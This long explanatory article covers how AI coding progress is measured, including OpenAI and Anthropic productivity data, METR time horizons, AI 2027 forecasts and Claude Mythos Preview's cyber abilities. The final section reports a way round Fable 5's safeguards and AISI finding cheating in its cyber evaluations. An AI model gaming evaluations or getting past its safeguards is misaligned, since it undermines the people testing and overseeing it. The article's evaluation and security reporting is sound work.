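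Cotra notes that her estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence. People voted with emoji, with little effort, and a person who works faster may still have to wait for a training run. Another reason to distrust such answers is that the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

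OpenAI more usefully asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes another small survey, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024. Both questions are hypothetical, and researchers might value colleagues for reasons other than output over three months. But neither answer suggests that productivity at OpenAI has risen by close to ten times.

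### OpenAI's record of research tasks

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help. OpenAI's researchers had given these tasks to agents in the course of their work, whereas benchmark designers choose tasks that software can grade.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

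Success varies widely with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents did worst at some of the most demanding programming, even though most benchmarks show the fastest progress in programming.

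These differences also make the trend hard to interpret. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from a change in the tasks that researchers hand over. For example, an agent that completes 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks would have an overall success rate of 36% if a fifth of its tasks were monitoring and the rest inference. If researchers learned what it is good at and raised the monitoring share to three-fifths, the rate would rise to 57% even though the agent had not improved. Conversely, researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work, which hides some of its improvement.

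Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers use 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time per person per day, 11 times as much as in May. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), on the company's first such report in September, explains why progress may not increase as much as this input. Tasks that are hard to automate take up more of the researchers' time as the others get faster, and computing power may become the next constraint. OpenAI's report also found that agents rarely did high-level planning.

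People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that the researchers who did the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These recollections are too few to establish a trend, but they give some evidence about where ideas come from, which task success rates don't measure.

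### Sixteen minutes against nine hours

Google published a similar record, for a single period, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam used both companies' data to calculate the task length at which their agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

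Naam then compared these with the 80% horizons expected from the models' ECI scores. The expected horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI, at roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, at roughly six hours. He concludes that charts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

Some of the 33-fold gap comes from how Naam measures it, because the nine-hour figure is a projection. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is Claude Mythos Preview's, at about four hours, or 15 times 16 minutes. The projection may be right, since OpenAI's October models were newer than Mythos Preview, but METR has not tested it.

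The two sets of times also refer to different people. METR's testers know less about each task than an expert in the field, who could be up to ten times as fast, by an estimate Naam cites. If OpenAI's times are for its own researchers, a task recorded as 16 minutes could take METR's testers well over two hours. With the full tenfold difference, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold.

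Success may also be defined differently. A METR task has clear instructions and an automatic test, while a researcher's request may leave out much of what they want, and they may reject a result that works. Naam's adjustment deals with some of this, but nobody has tested the same agents on the same tasks under both sets of rules, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from weaker performance and how much from stricter marking.

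Like the tenfold gap considered earlier, a constant gap would delay progress on real tasks without changing its growth rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 22 months if both horizons doubled every 131 days.

Naam says the two are not growing equally fast. He writes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart predicts. This claim is based only on OpenAI's data, because Google has published data for only one period.

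OpenAI's headline success rates allow a rough check. Take the middle of each range of task lengths (2.8 and 5.7 hours, using the geometric mean) and draw METR's curve through the two success rates for each month:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% success | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

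The 80% horizon hardly moved, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon more than doubled, at a pace close to METR's doubling time of 131 days. So whether real work is falling behind the benchmarks depends on the success rate used.

The 80% row is also much less reliable. Neither success rate in October was above 46%, so the curve has to extend far beyond the data to reach 80%. If the rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, more than twice as long, even though the agents had done worse. The 50% horizon would have changed by only 11 minutes. Naam uses more of OpenAI's data than these four numbers, so his 80% figure should be more reliable than the one in the table, and both are 16 minutes partly by luck.

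The gap in level is also smaller at a 50% success rate. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is about seven times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. A difference between expert and general times could explain most or all of that gap.

Naam is right that an 80% horizon of several hours on a benchmark doesn't mean an agent can be trusted with several hours of real research. His evidence that real progress is much slower is weaker. The nearly flat 80% row is a reason to expect slow change in systems that must be reliable, but OpenAI's own record shows rapid improvement for uses where an agent can fail half the time.

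### Shares of code and shares of research

AI companies often describe their progress by the share of their code that AI writes. Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported earlier that year that AI generated half of Google's new code. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and appeared days after the company filed to go public.

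Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed. Imagine a programmer who used to write 100 lines a day. She now writes 20 and an agent writes 80, and she spends the time saved checking the agent's lines. AI writes 80% of the code, but her output has not changed. A colleague who also used to write 100 lines a day now produces 800, of which an agent writes 640. AI's share is again 80%, but his output is eight times what it was. The share also can't exceed 100%, so a company at 80% can gain only 20 more points however much its tools improve. Companies may count AI-written code differently too, for instance by including short suggestions that a programmer accepts and then rewrites.

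The amount of code is a somewhat better measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Anthropic has since published an estimate that comes closer to measuring AI research automation than a count of lines of code does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading means that Claude directs the work under human supervision. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share of work that Claude leads is not the share of progress it causes. If the 26% consists mostly of routine experiments, the effect on the next model could be small. People at Anthropic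 told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting humans, with only some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

### What an agent is worth in dollars

None of these shares reflects cost. METR's expenditure horizon does, because it compares what agents and people achieve on the same budget. A model that can do a piece of research but is a worse use of money than a person will not speed the research up much.

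In October, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% in a month, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of human work. OpenAI evidently considers the agents worth the money, although it pays less than the list price. These figures don't show whether the last thousand dollars bought as much progress as the first. METR could test that by measuring an expenditure horizon for ordinary research tasks. A rising horizon would mean that companies could usefully spend more on agents and less on people, which is a more direct sign of automation than the share of code written by AI.

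The measure covers only agents working alone, but most researchers work with agents. To measure how agents affect these researchers, METR would like to see an experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI, according to The Decoder. The experiment would be expensive because an AI company would have to take agents away from some of its researchers for weeks. At OpenAI, the median researcher would rather lose 40% of the team than lose agents.

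## AI 2027 and other forecasts based on coding progress

In April 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its programming and then its research. In the story, AI overtakes the best human programmers, then the best AI researchers, then people in general, all within months of one another in 2027.

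*AI 2027* describes faster progress than its team expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a team member, explains that co-author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year. His median was 2028, meaning he thought an earlier date and a later one equally likely. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The essay suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile case, faster than about four in five of the futures the team considered possible.

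### From a time horizon to an automated programmer

To get from coding trends to a date, a forecaster extends METR's time horizon trend into the future, decides how long a horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers, and allows for faster growth once AI speeds up AI research.

The table shows how much the second and third steps matter. It starts from a 40-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time. In the last column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. These round numbers are illustrative, not the parameters of AI 2027.

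| Horizon needed to replace programmers | Doublings | Time if doublings stay at four months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A work-month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| A work-year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 23 months | 18 months |
| Ten work-years | 9.0 | 36 months | 24 months |
| No finite horizon is enough | – | never | 40 months |

With a constant doubling time, changing only the required horizon moves the date by 28 months. The shape of the curve hardly affects the date for a nearby target, but it changes the date greatly in the bottom row. Doublings that take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on total less than 40 months however many there are, so the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months. Eli Lifland, another of the authors, discusses when horizons "go infinite" in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview about the scenario.

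Nobody knows which row is right, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness of the method. They doubt that any finite horizon would be enough, and they say people strongly disagree about how much horizon growth should speed up.

The group replaced its model in December 2025. The new one tracks "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A method that halves the compute needed for a given ability counts the same as doubling the compute. The model first used the time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would take. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

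AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Such speed-ups bring later milestones closer. A milestone 36 months away without the speed-up would be about 21 months away if AI made progress 1.7 times as fast.

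### Present uplift as a starting point

By August 2026 the group preferred to extrapolate the uplift of programmers at the leading companies. In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If programmers now work *u* times as fast, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, and the doubling time is *d* months, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's median estimates as *u* = 2, *d* = 5 and *U* = 20. The wait is then 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months. Changing one number at a time, within the values the update discusses, gives these dates:

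| Assumption changed | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 months | spring 2030 |

The forecast date depends most on the present uplift, *u*, and estimates of it differ widely. The figure of 4 is the average answer in an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026. The figure of 1.04 comes from METR's second trial, which METR believes understated the benefit, and Kokotajlo treats it as roughly a lower bound. METR's first trial found that AI slowed programmers down, which makes *u* − 1 negative, so the formula gives no date.

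A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date. This agreement is weaker support for the date than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three. The forecasters acknowledge in the update that they may have leaned towards their existing views when choosing parameters, though they tried not to look at the results as they did so.

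One wrong input can shift a forecast's date substantially, as older forecasts by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson show. According to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they came close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. Cotra based her estimate mainly on one paper about one task. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7, and 200% a year to a factor of 243.

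### The authors' dates since 2025

The authors have revised their forecasts in both directions:

| Published | Forecaster | Event | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Rapid self-improvement ("intelligence explosion") | 2028 |
| 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 (model: December 2028) |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
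| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | probably in 2027 |

The April 2026 date comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines research behind AI 2027, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

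The latest change is the largest, and it followed METR's investigation at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts this measure five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher some time in 2027, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

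They tried several methods, and each gave its own date for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Keep only the model's simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the trend in "research taste" (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
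| Extend Anthropic's record of how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The February date moves later when the model must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

The five methods mostly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data, because all five rely heavily on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. As with Cotra's old estimate of efficiency, the result depends mostly on a single source. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain, its own contribution is a speed-up of between 1.24 and 2.6. The lower figure is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, and would have justified little change in anyone's forecast.

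In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts the direction of the change but not its size. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks much of the change was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been reporting faster progress.

AI 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so a pause by governments or companies would delay its milestones without proving its forecasts wrong.

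### From 16 hours to a work-month

A much simpler forecast extrapolates the time horizon without modeling AI research. In March 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A work-month is 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4). That is about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 24 if it doubles every seven.

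Kinniment and colleagues have since measured newer models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released Astra, a work-month is only 2.1 doublings away:

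| Starting point | Work-month at 3.6 months per doubling | Work-month at 7 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | April 2027 | November 2027 |

At the doubling time of 129 days that Malo and colleagues calculate for models since 2023, the second row would give late May 2027.

The newer measurement narrows the range from 12 months to seven. It implies 1.3 doublings in about six months, or 4.5 months each, which is between the two assumed rates. The real doubling time over that period could be longer, because 16 hours was a minimum, and METR also changed its tasks. "About a week" is also vague, and whether it means 30 hours or 50 changes the answer by nearly three months at the faster rate. All these dates are for succeeding half the time on tasks that software can score, which is well short of doing a month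 of an employee's work.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) made a similar projection by extending the trend in a capabilities index. It projected a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. If these are working weeks, a horizon that starts at Astra's 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 17 weeks around the end of November 2027, almost a year earlier than projected.

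### Why curves that fit the past disagree about the future

Whether the doubling time is shrinking matters more than its current value. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested this on four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test. It fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date (the fastest). Because Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizon, a straight line for that measure means a constant doubling time.

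A curve with more parameters can nearly always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the earliest AI models, compared the curve's predictions with later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the six months following the fitted data.

On the first three measures, two straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate of growth. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in speed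 would have been easy to miss.

A six-month check cannot settle what happens after two years. The three curves below all start at 38 minutes two years ago and pass through 40 hours today:

| Curve | One year ago | In 6 months | In 12 months | In 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 6.7 h | 85 h | 170 h | 550 h |
| Constant doubling time of 4 months | 5 h | 113 h | 320 h | 2,560 h |
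| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 3.6 h | 206 h | 1,830 h | about 50 million h |

A year ago the curves differed by less than a factor of two. METR's interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from five to 66 hours, so measurements from that time could not have distinguished the curves. Even the gap six months from now would fit inside an interval that wide. After two years, the horizon is about three months or 25,000 working years, depending on the curve.

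The bottom row more plausibly means that the horizon would stop being a useful measure within about two years, since the last figure is absurd as a prediction about real tasks.

### Arguments for a slowdown

Epoch AI's result can also support a forecast of slower growth. Growth sped up when companies began to use far more reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. A company can make such a shift only once. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute, and total training compute triples every year. Raising the share to 50% within a year multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 150. The next year it can grow at most sixfold, even if the company uses all its training compute for reinforcement learning, and after that only as fast as the total. If reinforcement learning drove the faster growth, growth could slow again.

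Total compute has limits too. If each year's leading model costs four times as much to train as the last, the cost rises from $1 billion to $64 billion in three years. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so extra money cannot always make compute grow faster. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project says that growth in both compute and human labour slows over time in its model. If AI has not automated coding before that slowdown, doing so could take much longer.

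Rising revenue weakens the argument that training costs will slow AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew tenfold a year for several years, and forecasts further growth of five to seven times a year. As long as revenue grows faster than training costs, companies can pay for larger models, but more revenue would not fix a shortage of electricity.

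The same update lists obstacles that the forecasting model leaves out. Lifland thinks a shortage of good training data would probably delay an automated coder a little. Brendan Halstead, the third author, suggests that the limit may be whether people can trust an AI's judgement and intentions, which could improve more slowly than its technical skill. He put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, down from the model's 70%, and by January 2035 at 80%, down from almost 90%. So in August, one of the forecasters behind the short timelines still saw a one-in-five chance that the leading company would need human programmers in 2035.

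METR's work at Anthropic provides some evidence against an early slowdown. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted that analysis, and an investigation in the autumn of 2026 might not detect a shortage of chips or power that begins in 2028.

### Automated coders and general AI are different events

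Crowd forecasts and surveys of researchers often give much later dates than the AI Futures Project does. Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and people checked.

| Event | What has to happen | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
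| Automated coder | A company would give up its programmers before it gave up AI coding | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI alone beats the best human researchers working without AI | probably 2027 (AI Futures Project, November 2026) |
| "Weak" or "strong" general AI on Metaculus | A system meets a fixed list of abilities, sometimes including robotics | about five years from 2025 |
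| High-level machine intelligence | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 (median, survey of AI researchers in 2023) |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can do every job, and employers use them | 2116 (the same survey) |

The forecast in the first row has a later date than the one in the second only because it is older. Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, once thought general AI was about 50 years away, according to Sarma and colleagues.

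The forecasts in the bottom two rows are 69 years apart, though they come from the same people in the same survey. Sarma and colleagues add that describing the same event differently in a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. A politician could therefore accurately quote either 2027 or 2116 as what experts expect.

Differing definitions explain only part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, reach very different conclusions. Forecasters also disagree about how quickly an automated researcher would lead to AI that can do everything else. The AI Futures Project thinks this could take months. Someone who expects experiments, factories and robots to remain slow could accept the 2027 date for automated research and still expect general AI decades later.

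The survey also predates most of the progress in coding agents. Its median forecast for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence was already 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

### Forecasts that have already come due

AI 2027 grades its own predictions. An early grading put progress at 65% of the story's pace. An essay on Second Thoughts notes that much of this score came from benchmarks and data centres, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. In August 2026 a new grading raised the estimate to 70–90% and rated the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. But the story had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened. The largest error was predicting more public attention to AI than a survey found.

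AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025. Comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) note that the best score at that point was 75%. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged the August predictions essentially fulfilled a month late, which is generous for SWE-bench, since the record was still 80.9% in February 2026. Faulty tasks in the benchmark may have made 85% impossible for a model that solved the problems honestly.

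The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, in which AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) and members of the public answer the same questions. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compares the forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it.

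| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027: SWE-bench, end of August 2025 | 85% | 75% |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve: 80% horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 27 minutes |
| AI 2027: largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Most of the LEAP panel: 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | passed in April 2026 |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
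| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The second row looks like a large miss because the accelerating curve is so steep that a forecast can be wrong by a factor of nine at a given date when progress is only about four months behind it. One commenter saw GPT-5's horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the curve, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in the spring of 2026.

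The forecast curve is again ahead of measured time horizons. According to Naam, the original scenario predicted that AI would by now complete tasks that take people months, whereas METR's newest measurement is about a week. Revenue and the speed-up of research, however, are ahead of the scenario. AI evidently began to speed up research before it could do very long tasks alone, probably because it mostly assists people. The time horizon is therefore a doubtful way to estimate when recursive self-improvement will happen, even if it accurately tracks the tasks METR tests.

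Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often predicted growth halfway between the old and new trends. He also failed to appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees small gains in percentage points at first and expects later gains to be the same size will underestimate progress.

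Forecasts about the wider economy have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he sees none. The panel's typical forecast was that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Todd's estimate of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

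## Claude Mythos Preview and coding skill in cyberattacks

Progress in AI coding had already had one consequence by April 2026, although forecasters mostly argue about what it will lead to in 2027 or later. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

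Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for cyberattacks. Rathod (2026) quotes the company's security team, which called these abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 showed similar skill within about a month, which fits that explanation.

### Why skill at repair is also skill at attack

An online shop might show each order on a web page whose URL ends in the order number. The code checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the order belongs to that visitor. To fix this, a coding agent has to read the code, notice that it does something its author did not intend, and confirm the fault by opening somebody else's order. An attacker has to take the same steps, but then copies other customers' addresses instead of adding the missing check.

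This overlap makes it hard to block attacks without also blocking repairs. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, apparently because officials had learned of a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) claims that the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A safeguard that refused every such request would also block ordinary debugging.

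A serious attack usually takes more than one flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to combine weaknesses into a complete attack. This takes planning over many steps, as a long coding project does.

Defenders have some advantages. They have the full source code, can search it before release, and can protect every user with one repair. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations with early access found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly eight weeks. That is an average of about 200 each, so a team that could check and repair five a week would need 40 weeks. Anthropic now considers checking and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, to be the bottleneck.

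Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says AI models now help attackers exploit newly repaired flaws within hours, often before organisations have installed the update. Willison (2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's worry that if a model keeps finding flaws as long as someone pays for the search, defenders have to outspend attackers. A web browser's millions of users can share that cost, but a hospital with custom software would have to pay alone.

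### AISI's simulated attack on a company network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, published results from its own tests of Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

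The harder test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before, averaged 16 steps.

In May AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that it was better at this test than the earlier version, since two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least this wide about a quarter of the time. The later version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that simulation before.

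The simulation lacked much of what protects a real company, including active defenders and defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI gave the model network access at the start, so it did not have to break in. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access, and says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

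The lack of alarms matters most for repeated attempts. With a 30% chance of success each time, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. On a monitored network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders, who could then shut the attacker out. But the test may also understate the model's ability, because AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens and the model was still improving at that limit.

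Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. According to Epoch AI, they argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet caused no catastrophe when it launched. This is good evidence that releasing such a model does not lead to disaster within weeks. It is weaker evidence about the longer term, because OpenAI can block misuse and ban users of its own model, and attackers need time to learn what a new tool can do.

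### How fast the cyber time horizon is growing

AISI also measures a time horizon for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow to 2.8 times its length at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

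AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether the two models are part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump. This caution is justified because two data points cannot establish a trend and the test was too easy for both models. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test does not show where it would start to fail.

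The 4.7-month estimate is better supported. Leaving out any one model changes it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. However, the two sets of tasks may share some errors, because both rely on estimates of how long humans would take on many of the longest tasks.

AISI's most recent figures, from July 2026, show that the rate depends on how much computing the model may use. The earlier estimates allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and it holds back the newest models most because they make better use of extra tokens.

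AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14. The higher limit also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. If the doubling time at the lower limit was still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher limit, and horizons would grow 17-fold a year instead of sixfold. A government that wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do should give more weight to results at the higher limit.

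AISI had listed no newer doubling time by late November. In July it reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which could make some scores too high. Other tests suggest that progress continued. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What companies and governments did, week by week

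Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of major banks about the model on the day of the announcement. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of banks at five.

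| Date | Event | Weeks since the announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview; US officials warn banks | 0 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 8 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users | 9 |
| 12 June | US government bars foreign nationals from both models | 9 |
| 30 June | US government lifts the ban | 12 |
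| 31 August | Financial Stability Board warns G20 governments | 21 |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens a wider programme with three levels of access | 26 |
| 19 November | UK financial regulators propose guidance | 32 |
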